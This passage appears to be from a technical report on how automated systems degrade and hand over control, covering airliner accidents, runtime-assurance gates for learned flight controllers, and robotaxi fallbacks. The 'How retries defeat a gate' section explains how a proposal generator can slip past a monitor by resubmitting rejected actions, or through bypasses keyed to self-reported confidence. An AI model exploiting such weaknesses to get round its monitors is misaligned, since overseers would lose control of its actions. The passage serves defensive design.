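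The same fault occurred on another Qantas A330 that December. By then Airbus had issued a procedure specifying which switches to use when the fault message appeared. The crew turned off the faulty air data after 28 seconds, without needing a better understanding of the software.

Qantas 72 gives only partial support to pilots who want a way to override the computers. The false command lasted less than two seconds, so an override switch would probably have come too late for the first pitch-down. It might have prevented the second if the crew had used it in the minutes between the two. But they would have had to give up stall protection while stall warnings were sounding, without knowing what was wrong.

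Airbus's permanent fix removed the 1.2-second storage period and added a check for readings that jump back and forth. If a unit fails that check, the computers stop using its air data for the rest of the flight.

### Air France 447: from disconnection to impact

Air France 447, also an A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigation agency, concludes that ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes. These forward-facing tubes measure the pressure of the oncoming air, which the aircraft uses to calculate its speed.

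The ADIRUs were working, but ice can block several probes at once. This was a common-cause failure, so comparing the three speed sources could not show which one to trust. When the computers detected a sudden drop in several measured speeds, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected and the aircraft went from normal to alternate law, as its designers intended.

| Time (UTC) | Events |
|---|---|
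| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. The copilot in the right seat takes control and pulls the nose up. The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. |
| 2:10:16 | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds, then mentions alternate law. |
| 2:10:36 | The speed on the left display becomes valid again and reads 223 knots, about 50 less than before the climb. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. The pilot applies full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up. |
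| About 2:11:06 | All three displayed speeds agree, at 185 knots. The aircraft soon peaks at about 38,000 feet. |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. Within seconds the speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| About 2:12:17 | The pilot lowers the nose. The speeds become valid and the stall warning returns. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board. |

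The flight lasted four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew had much less time to prevent the stall. The first pull on the stick sent the aircraft climbing at up to 7,000 feet per minute. The engines could not sustain such a climb at that altitude, so the aircraft lost speed as it gained height. In less than a minute it was outside the range of speeds and angles at which it could keep flying.

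The stall warning depended on the angle of attack. The aircraft's systems were designed to treat the angle readings as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, and the warning stopped without a valid reading. The measured speeds fell below that limit in the deepest part of the stall.

As a result, the warning encouraged the wrong action. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose, the readings became valid and the alarm sounded. At least twice, he then pulled the nose up and the alarm stopped. The BEA thinks it was probably too late to recover by the time the captain returned, so a continuous warning might not have saved the aircraft. But the intermittent alarm made it harder for the captain to work out what was happening.

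When the stall warning had no valid input, it was silent, just as it is in safe flight. A separate "stall warning unavailable" signal would have distinguished the two cases. The same weakness exists in the Gemini CLI check that allows a tool call when the model's reply is empty. An agent's monitor should distinguish "no problem found" from "no data".

### What the Air France crew could and could not infer

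The copilots recognised within about 11 seconds that they had a speed problem. They still had usable readings of pitch, altitude and engine thrust. The copilot who was not flying noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. Neither pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which involved setting a known pitch and thrust. A synthetic voice repeated "stall" for most of a minute, but neither pilot mentioned the warning.

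Other facts were much harder to work out. The computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but the crew received no message about it. The screen listed only the consequences, including the lost autopilot and the change of control law. It also showed a maximum speed without a minimum, which may have made the crew more afraid of flying too fast than too slowly. The A330 shakes only when it is near a stall, but the copilots' training had linked shaking to excessive speed as well.

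The cockpit did not display the angle of attack. The flight director, a pair of bars that show a pilot which way to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times, and at some points indicated that the nose should go up while the stall warning was sounding. The copilot who was not flying also could not easily see how far his colleague was pulling the stick.

Alternate law also removed a clue that the aircraft was nearing a stall. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot slowing towards a stall has to pull harder and harder on the stick to stay level. In alternate law, the A330 automatically acts to hold its flight path, so it can slow down and stall without the pilot pulling on the stick.

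The flight recorders give firm evidence of the pilots' inputs and words, but the BEA had to infer what the pilots were thinking. The recorders did not store the speed on the right-hand display or the position of the flight director bars, and investigators reconstructed the bars' movements afterwards. It is therefore plausible but unproven that the pilot was following the bars.

### A common-cause failure in the human backup

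The BEA does not attribute the accident simply to an unusually weak crew. It studied earlier flights on which A330s and A340s had lost their speed readings in cruise and found that no crew had carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. Almost all the crews that heard a stall warning considered it surprising and irrelevant.

Those flights had stayed close to their intended paths, so they did not reveal the danger. Airbus, Air France and the regulators focused on the probes and considered the existing procedure adequate protection in the meantime. Nobody noticed that crews repeatedly failed to use it. For an agent, the equivalent would be a year of alerts that the bookkeeper ignored without any harm. The company might count these incidents as successes, although they show that its human check does not work.

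Air France 447's copilots had never practised flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude. They had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, in simulator sessions where they knew what was coming. At cruising height the margin before a stall is much smaller, and no planned exercise can reproduce the surprise. Pilots also get little practice in service because the autopilot normally flies the cruise, so reliable automation can weaken their ability to take over when it fails.

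Designers expected the crew to steady the aircraft, then diagnose the fault and choose the right procedure. The BEA points out that a sudden loss of understanding can remove both these defences, and says that the safety model is then in "common failure mode". On Air France 447, the crew's confusion made the flying worse, and the unstable flight path made the fault harder to diagnose.

The handover probably did not need to be so complete. The left-hand speed reading was wrong for only 29 seconds and the right-hand one for at most 61. A simple automatic mode that kept the wings level and held a set pitch and thrust for a minute would not have needed airspeed data. It would have had to add power, because the engines were running at 84% of their rated fan speed and level flight needed 95%. Designers would have to show that such a mode was safe in other emergencies, but this case suggests that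 losing one kind of data should not automatically end every autopilot function.

People on the ground did not notice the loss either. Radio contact over that part of the Atlantic was often poor, so controllers in Brazil and Senegal treated the silence as normal. An error in the flight plan's format had prevented a satellite link from connecting, and that link would probably have alerted a controller to the loss of height. The first emergency messages went out about six hours after the crash. Faster alerts could not have prevented the accident, but the delay shows the danger of treating silence as normal, which a spacecraft's command-loss timer avoids.

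### The A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched down without a command from the pilots. AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* identifies it as flight 1230. According to Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family*, French investigators reported that the descent lasted several seconds before the autopilot corrected it. This time the autopilot stayed engaged, so the crew did not suddenly have to take over.

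Airbus's analysis pointed to one of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), version ELAC B L104. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* reports the company's explanation that intense solar radiation may corrupt data the flight controls need.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive on 28 November, 29 days after the event. From the next day, airlines had to replace or modify the computer before flying an affected aircraft again, except for up to three short flights without passengers to take it to a place where the work could be done. The FAA issued a matching directive for American operators, also on 28 November (FAA, 2026).

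The replacement was an earlier version, L103+. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* explains that the software fix essentially reversed a recent update. Installing it took a few hours at most, so airlines could do it between flights, although some older aircraft needed new hardware.

The cause remained uncertain well after the recall. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July, still cites a preliminary Airbus assessment in which the computer's malfunction is only a "possible contributing factor". The new directive keeps the ban on L104 but lets airlines install approved versions other than L103+. It does not explain why the computer's monitoring channel failed to prevent the movement.

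Even so, it was reasonable to act before the cause was certain. EASA describes a worst case in which the elevators move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure. A few hours of work per aircraft and a weekend of disruption were minor compared with that risk. The decision was also easier because engineers could return to a known earlier version of the software and did not have to design and test a new one in a hurry.

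A spare ELAC offers little protection if it runs the same flawed version, which thousands of other aircraft also had. The SECs, which are designed differently, can take over when an ELAC shuts down, but that does not help if a wrong command has already reached the elevators.

Reverting to earlier software also has limits. It helps against solar radiation only if the earlier version copes better with corrupted data. Engineers must also first trace the fault to a particular version, and airlines kept flying with L104 for four weeks while Airbus did so. Reverting can even restore an old fault, as Lunar Trailblazer's restarts did.

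A company whose agent starts misreading invoices after a model update could go back to the previous model if it had kept that model's settings and made sure the supplier still offered it. It should also check any notes the newer model wrote that the older one would read.

### When to hand control to a person

On Qantas 72, the wrong command ended before anyone could usefully intervene. Designers cannot rely on a human to catch the mistakes of a function that acts this fast, so they have to build in checks on its inputs and limits on what it can do. People can still decide whether to leave the function on, but only if they know its data are suspect.

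Air France 447 shows that handing control to people is not automatically safer than keeping it. The computers correctly stopped relying on the measured speeds, but they handed control to two copilots who had less than a minute to prevent a stall. A handover is reasonable only if the person has enough time, can tell which information to trust and has recently practised the task. Some of the copilots' readings were trustworthy, but no message identified which, and the copilots had not practised flying in those conditions.

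In both accidents the crew received many messages, but none identified the main problem, which was failed air data from unit 1 on Qantas 72 and disagreement between the speed sources on Air France 447. For Qantas 72, the ATSB judged that improving the faulty unit's ability to detect its own errors mattered more than redesigning the display of warnings. On Air France 447 the computers had already detected the disagreement, so a clearer message would have been enough to inform the crew.

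In the A320 recall, engineers and regulators had time to choose the earlier software version while the aircraft were on the ground, so pilots did not have to diagnose anything in flight. This works well for faults introduced by a software change, but it can't help the first time such a fault occurs.

These cases support Airbus's practice of matching the flight control system's authority to the reliability of its information, but they also show how the practice can fail. The system can switch off too little, so that a protection acts on false data, as on Qantas 72. It can also switch off too much and leave a person with several new jobs at once, as on Air France 447.

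The invoice-paying agent has an advantage over an airliner because it can usually stop before handing control to a person. Suppose a supplier's bank details in the database differ from those on an invoice at 3 a.m. The harness can hold that supplier's payments and keep reporting. Its alert should identify the two conflicting sources, list any payments already on their way and state that nothing else will go to that supplier until someone resolves the conflict. If the alert read only "agent stopped: error", a tired bookkeeper would have to work all of this out.

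The bookkeeper also needs to stay in practice. If the agent has paid every invoice for two years, the bookkeeper may no longer know how to make a payment by hand, or may find that the login has expired. The company could have the bookkeeper do the whole job without the agent for one morning a month. Some of those mornings should be unannounced, because the Air France copilots had trained for stalls only when they expected them.

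## Runtime assurance: a simple controller guarding a learned one in flight

Airbus engineers wrote specifications for their control laws and could check the software against them. A learned component gets its behaviour from training data, so nobody has a complete specification of what it should do. To let one fly an aircraft, engineers can use runtime assurance, which allows an unverified controller to act only while an independent check can still hand control to a trusted fallback. If something goes wrong, the aircraft should lose the learned controller first and keep the check and the fallback.

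### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is Simplex, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It combines an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify, a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module, or gate, that chooses between them. Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

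Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a slow program that they have proved always sorts a list correctly, and a much faster one that they can't verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A check then goes through the list once to confirm that the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program overruns its time limit, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a person replaced the fast program.

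Steering commands are harder to check, because it may be impossible to tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's gate therefore rejects only commands that might take the aircraft to a state from which the fallback could not stabilise it, and gives all others "the benefit of doubt".

Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal control software is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. In normal mode, the 777 should stay within conditions where the secondary controller could keep it stable.

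With Simplex, engineers don't have to verify the advanced controller, but they still have to show that its faults can't corrupt the gate or the fallback. They must also show that the fallback always runs in time and works correctly despite every fault they have planned for. Spirit's shutdown routine would not have met this second requirement, since any program that used the file system could block it. One of Sha's proposals is to build the fallback into its own circuits, where a fault in the operating system can't affect it.

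### When to switch

The gate has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still bring the vehicle to a safe condition without breaking a limit on the way. The states from which it can do this make up the recoverable set. A state is the list of numbers that describe the vehicle at one moment, such as its position, speed and direction.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, define such a set mathematically. In slightly simplified notation, the definition uses these quantities:

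- h(x) is the safety margin in state x. It is positive inside the limits, zero on a limit and negative beyond it. For a minimum altitude, it is the current altitude minus the minimum.
- φ(t, x) is the state that the vehicle would reach after t seconds if the fallback took over in state x. Engineers calculate it from a model of the vehicle.
- B is a smaller set of states in which the fallback can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely.

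If the fallback has T seconds to complete its manoeuvre, the recoverable set R is:

R = { x : h(φ(t, x)) ≥ 0 for all t from 0 to T, and φ(T, x) is in B }

In words, the vehicle stays within its limits throughout the manoeuvre and ends in a state where it can remain safe.

Now suppose that the gate makes a check at regular intervals. The switching condition is:

The monitor allows command u if every state the vehicle could reach under u before the next check is in R. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback immediately.

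The gate has to look ahead because the fallback can no longer guarantee a recovery once the vehicle has left R.

For example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a boundary it must not cross. Its brakes slow it at 4 m/s² after a half-second delay. It covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the delay and 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 m while braking, so it needs 60 m to stop.

A rule that switches to the brakes 50 m from the boundary is therefore too late. The car has 40 m left when the brakes start to work, so it crosses the boundary at about 9 m/s and stops 10 m beyond it. When the rule switched, the car had not broken any limit, but it could no longer brake hard enough to stop before the boundary.

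If the car is d metres from the boundary, travelling at speed v, with a delay τ and braking rate a, it is recoverable when:

d ≥ vτ + v²/(2a)

The required distance rises quickly with speed. At 30 m/s the car needs 127.5 m, so a fixed threshold of 60 m would also fail. The gate must allow for movement between checks too. If it checks ten times a second, a car at 20 m/s can travel 2 m before the next check, so the gate has to switch at 62 m, or earlier if the advanced controller might accelerate in that time.

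### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The unverified controller can also be a person. One of Sha's examples is a hospital pump that gives patients more morphine when they press a button and must be safe however often they press it. On the F-16 fighter, a similar arrangement protects pilots who are about to fly into the ground.

Hard turns can make a fighter pilot faint or lose track of which way is up. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, and the Air Force began using it in late 2014.

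The system works in the background as follows.

1. It takes the aircraft's position and movement from the navigation system and the shape of the ground from a stored digital map.
2. It uses data on the aircraft's performance to predict whether a collision is imminent.
3. At the last moment when a recovery will still work, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

This late trigger is the system's switching condition. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that pulled up much earlier would interfere with them. The system needs no input from the pilot, so it can act even when the pilot is unconscious. Pilots can also override it, which would help if the stored map were wrong.

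Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, perhaps because it predates the latest save. In one case, a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard fainted during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system rolled the falling aircraft upright, and the student regained consciousness and helped pull it up.

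Before the system entered service, testers flew 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures, according to Air Combat Command. That is strong evidence, but even if the tests were independent and represented real use, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in 560 pull-ups at the 95% confidence level. The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, which would leave 2% that it can't.

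Auto GCAS has an easier task than most gates. It only has to prevent collisions with the ground, which doesn't move, and the aircraft usually has empty sky to climb into. A gate for a learned controller has to guard against many more kinds of failure.

### Machine-learned agents fly the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to imitate other aircraft and test experimental control systems. In December 2022, machine-learned agents flew it for the first time. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flights that month, in which agents from two research programmes manoeuvred against simulated opponents.

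One of these programmes was Air Combat Evolution (ACE), run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. ACE made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). In September 2023, an agent flew the X-62A against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes this as the first such test in the air.

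*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across the 21 flights. Engineers retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*.

The engineers could work this fast because they left the aircraft's "safety trips" unchanged. The trips date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said things still look bad for a moment after a trip and then slowly get better. He also said every test counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16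 flight.

The safety pilots could disconnect the agent themselves at any time, though Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. The team also increased the difficulty gradually, from defensive manoeuvres to attacks to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph.

These results show that a gate can make it practical to test a learned controller in a real fighter. They are less informative about how the gate would perform without people, because two pilots were on board and Kohler doesn't report how often the automatic trips disconnected an agent. If disconnections were rare, the flights mainly tested the agents and provided little evidence about the gate.

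The X-62A loses functions in a better order than Air France 447 did. On Air France 447, the computers disconnected the autopilot and left a surprised crew to steady the aircraft. On the X-62A, the automatic system steadies the aircraft before a test pilot who is expecting the handover takes control, and human command is the last function that remains.

The Air Force has since given agents harder tasks and other aircraft. In April 2026, agents on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts over eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). That month, engineers also installed an agent from an outside supplier and tested stricter safety rules that hold an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users (Tinker Air Force Base, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). By July, an agent was flying an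 F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with people supervising (DARPA, 2026).

### Sharing control near a limit

A sudden switch can waste much of an aircraft's ability, because the advanced controller loses all control even if only a small correction is necessary. Singletary and colleagues tested a gentler method, Guardrails, on the X-62A in September 2024. It calculates how close the aircraft is to the edge of the recoverable set and mixes two commands accordingly:

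command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The backup's share of the command, λ, depends on the margin h that would remain if the backup manoeuvre started now. While h is positive, λ = e^(−βh). Once h reaches zero, λ = 1 and the backup has full control. Engineers choose β to set how gradually the backup takes over. If β is 1, the backup gets 5% of the command at a margin of 3 and 61% at a margin of 0.5.

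The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, which takes the aircraft away from a forbidden area without climbing or descending. The team flew 14 test scenarios in five flights, with a human pilot in place of an AI agent, told to try to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then to dive below 18,700, but the aircraft stayed between the two. The pilot kept some control throughout and regained full control after turning away from a limit.

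Singletary and colleagues count all 14 scenarios as successes, although the aircraft exceeded its g-limits by a fraction of a g. The software enforced these limits simply by capping the command at 4 g, and the aircraft overshot because its real response was more complicated than the modeled one. A wider margin or a better model could fix this. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. Giving the backup more control would have reduced the bobbing, but the team preferred to leave the pilot more authority.

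The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests. Guardrails did not prevent this because it had no limit on speed loss. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

### Can engineers replace the learned part freely?

A safety case is the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Under runtime assurance, that argument is supposed to depend on the gate and the fallback, so that engineers can retrain or replace the learned controller without redoing it. An official involved in the December 2022 flights said the safety trips let engineers update an agent and fly it again within hours without safety or airworthiness problems.

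Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when this promise holds. They call the part that proposes actions the generator, and it can be a learned controller, a language model or anything else. Their guarantee covers every possible generator, including one that tries to defeat the gate, provided that three conditions hold:

- The gate calculates the whole set of actions that it will allow, and the chance that this set contains an unsafe action is small and known. Wan and colleagues call this setwise soundness.
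- The generator has no way around the gate. If its proposal is in the set, the system carries it out, and if not, the fallback takes over.
- Engineers have shown in advance that the allowed actions and the fallback keep the system within its limits, except with a small known probability.

Checking the whole set guards against the worst possible generator, which would pick an unsafe action whenever the set contained one. In that worst case, the chance of carrying out an unsafe proposal equals the chance that the set contains one. If the set contains only safe actions, it doesn't matter how the generator chooses among them.

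### How retries defeat a gate

A common type of gate breaks the condition on sets because it tests each proposal separately. Suppose a planning program proposes ten different paths past an obstacle, and all ten are unsafe. The gate's statistical test wrongly approves an unsafe path 5% of the time. The planner submits one path after another until the gate approves one. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one unsafe path gets through is:

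1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

With 50 paths the chance rises to 92%. The planner doesn't need to be hostile, since many planners routinely try again after a rejection.

The errors may not be independent. If the same flaw in the test affects every path equally, retrying doesn't raise the risk above 5%, but if the errors never coincide, the risk for ten paths is 50%. Engineers who know only that each test has a 5% error rate can't tell which case they are in.

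They could avoid the problem by calculating the allowed actions from the state of the vehicle. Suppose the car is moving at 20 m/s and its sensor puts the boundary 100 m away, give or take 5 m. Once a second, the gate uses the worst case, 95 m, and the stopping formula to calculate which accelerations would still let the car stop in time. Any acceleration up to about 2.4 m/s² passes. The gate will reject a proposal of 3 m/s² however many times the planner submits it. The remaining risk is that the true distance is less than 95 m.

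A less accurate sensor makes the car slower, but not necessarily less safe. With a perfect sensor, the acceleration limit would be about 3.1 m/s². If the error could be as large as 20 m, the limit would be zero.

Wan and colleagues add up the risks over a whole mission as follows:

chance of breaking a limit ≤ Γ + Σεₜ + η

Here Γ is the chance that the true state is ever outside the gate's estimated bounds, such as 95 to 105 m. The term εₜ is the chance that the gate miscalculates the allowed set at step t, and η is the risk left over from the engineers' original proof.

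Small errors at each step can make this bound useless. An εₜ of 0.01% adds up to 100% over 10,000 steps. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed calculation with no random element, which engineers can verify once and makes every εₜ zero. The total risk is then Γ + η, however long the mission lasts, provided Γ covers the whole mission.

The ban on bypasses also covers less obvious shortcuts, such as letting the gate skip its check whenever the generator reports high confidence. A faulty generator could report high confidence in everything and disable the gate. The generator can safely narrow the set of allowed actions, however, because removing actions can't add an unsafe one.

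Classic Simplex is a special case of this result, in which the gate observes the vehicle's full state and receives one proposal at a time. The X-62A seems to come fairly close. Its safety trips respond to the aircraft's condition, not to the agent's explanation of a manoeuvre, so they don't change when the agent is replaced. Engineers still have to test whether each new version performs well, because a worse agent would trigger the fallback more often and get less done.

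Wan and colleagues offer proofs but no experiments. The proofs cover a single gate on the only route to the controls. Extending them to a system with several gates on separate routes would take new work, and many AI agents with several tools would probably operate that way.

### When the sensors cannot tell two situations apart

A gate that rejects everything is safe but useless. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on how useful any safe gate can be when two situations look alike.

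Suppose the car is 80 m from the boundary, still travelling at 20 m/s. On a dry road it needs 60 m to stop. On a wet road its brakes manage only 2 m/s², so it needs 110 m. Continuing at the same speed for another half second is safe on the dry road but not on the wet one. The limit is:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the chance that the gate allows the action on the wet road, β is the chance that it blocks the action on the dry road, and δ measures how different the two roads look to the sensors, from 0 (identical) to 1 (impossible to confuse).

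If wet and dry roads look identical to the sensors, and engineers accept a 1% chance of wrongly approving the action on a wet road, the gate can approve it at most 1% of the time on a dry road. If δ is 0.3, the limit rises to 31%. A better gate design can't raise the limit, because the sensors don't supply the information it would need.

Engineers can still make the car safe, but they have to restrict when or how it drives. They could allow it out only in dry weather, or make it always drive as if the road were wet, which means switching to the brakes at least 110 m from the boundary. Better sensors would help only if they could distinguish a wet road from a dry one.

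### Limits that nobody wrote down

A gate protects only what its designers included in the limits. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tested this in a driving simulator. The car had a route with checkpoints, forbidden zones and a limited budget for finishing the trip. It was then given faulty commands that did not necessarily cause a crash, but made it skip a checkpoint, head towards a forbidden zone or waste time.

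A Simplex gate that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults in 108 runs. The car completed its mission 44% of the time, the same as with no gate. A gate that also predicted the effect of each command on the mission raised the completion rate to 73% and cut the rate of entry into forbidden zones from 31% to 15%.

The better gate still detected only 59% of the infeasible missions, even though the designers had given it the exact mission. The main tests used a simple planner with faults that the researchers had inserted, so the figures can't be applied directly to a learned controller on a real road. But the ordinary Simplex gate's result of zero doesn't depend on these details, because the gate had no information about checkpoints and so couldn't detect when the car missed one.

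The X-62A's 200 limits have the same weakness in principle, because they can keep an aircraft flying safely while its agent chases the wrong target. The safety pilot might notice, which is another reason to keep a person in place who can see what the agent is doing.

### What the method needs

**A measurable state.** Auto GCAS can use satellite navigation to find the aircraft's position and a stored map to find the ground. The gate must also account for measurement error. If it uses 13 measurements, and each has a range that contains the true value 95% of the time, all 13 ranges are right together only about 51% of the time, assuming independent errors. Engineers therefore need a range for the whole state, which will be wider.

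The problem is harder when a learned component also supplies the measurements, for example by recognising pedestrians in a camera image. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a Simplex layer around controllers based on large general-purpose models. They warn that perception errors carry over into the simplified description of the world that the gate checks. They want each component to report its uncertainty and output "unknown" when it can't make a reliable judgement. That would avoid the mistake in the A330's stall warning, which stopped sounding when its data became invalid.

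The gate needs a model to predict what each command would do. Guardrails treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. This model was accurate enough for the tests, apart from the small overshoots in g. A wrong model can cause a much larger error, as when a car's gate uses a dry-road model and switches to the brakes 50 m too late in the rain. Engineers can measure how an aircraft responds to its controls, but nobody has an equally good model of how a person will respond to an AI agent's email.

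**The fallback has to work from whatever state the aircraft is in when the switch occurs.** The turn Guardrails uses assumes that the aircraft is upright, so a pilot flying upside down would need a different backup. Auto GCAS handles this by rolling the wings level before it pulls up. The fallback also has to work with whatever has already failed. The Lewis satellite had a tested safe mode, but it could not hold the satellite steady once the thrusters were slightly unbalanced, so even a perfectly timed switch to that mode would not have saved the satellite.

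## Driverless cars: stopping safely and asking a remote human

When something fails, a driverless car can usually stop, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying. Driverless taxis have two fallbacks, which are to stop on their own or to ask a person in a distant office for advice. Both fallbacks have failed in San Francisco. In 2023 a Cruise car made the wrong kind of stop after a collision, and in 2025 many Waymo cars asked for advice at the same time and waited in the road for answers.

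### The minimal risk condition

A minimal risk condition is the safe state that a driverless car must be able to reach unaided, ideally parked at the roadside. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, summarises the industry standard for cars that drive themselves within a restricted area or set of conditions. These cars must handle their own failures and stop safely without anyone taking over, whereas an airliner can hand control to its pilots.

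The best way for a driverless car to stop depends on which of its systems still work. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, ranked its cars' failures by how much driving ability remained. The ranking appears in a technical report on the 2023 collision that the engineering firm Exponent wrote for Cruise, and that Cruise filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

| Degraded state | What has failed | What the car does |
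|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something harmless that needs servicing | Carries on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Part of a safety system, but tolerably | Finishes the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and goes in for repair |
| 3 | Something that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over at the roadside and parks |
| 4 | Part of the main self-driving system | Switches to a backup, slows gradually and steers clear of high-risk places such as junctions |
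| 5 | All of the main self-driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The car abandons its trip first and gives up its choice of where to stop only later. In state 5 it may end up blocking traffic, which is better than driving without its main system. But this order helps only if the car correctly judges what it can still do and what is around it.

A stopped car may not stay safe either. Unlike a spacecraft in safe mode, a waiting robotaxi has only its battery for power. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge over the holiday and blocked traffic in San Francisco.

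### Advice from a distant office

When a car's software has low confidence in how to proceed, it can send a question to a remote assistance agent. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its agents answer specific questions from the car, whose software can use or reject the answers. The agents do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. The one-way delay is typically 150 milliseconds for agents in American offices and 250 for those abroad.

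Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven companies for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators* and found that most work in a similar way. Tesla is an exception because its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles ask for help.

A car that does its own driving can still drive if it loses its connection to the remote human. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says that if nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

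A remote human's quick answer can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the NTSB, the car sent a human agent in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

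The human channel was available but lacked integrity. The car had already done the right thing, and the human's advice undid it. The companies assured Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But software can reject only advice it recognises as dangerous, and this car had asked for help because it could not confidently identify what it had detected.

### Cruise, October 2023: a safe stop that dragged a pedestrian

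On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan driven by a human hit a pedestrian on a San Francisco crossing and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. Exponent reconstructed what followed, timing events from the moment the Cruise car touched her.

| Seconds | Events |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. |
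| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer. |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 1.78 | It stops, for less than a tenth of a second. |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, with her underneath, and reaches 7.7 mph. |
| 5.8 | It detects that one rear wheel has turned by a different amount from the others, enters a degraded state and begins an immediate stop. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). |

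Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But an attentive driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

The car drove on because of two errors. Its response to a collision depended partly on which side had been hit. Just before the impact, the laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software misjudged her position and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software treated a side impact as less severe and directed the car to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map labelled the lane's edge wrongly, so it drove on to find a better place to stop.

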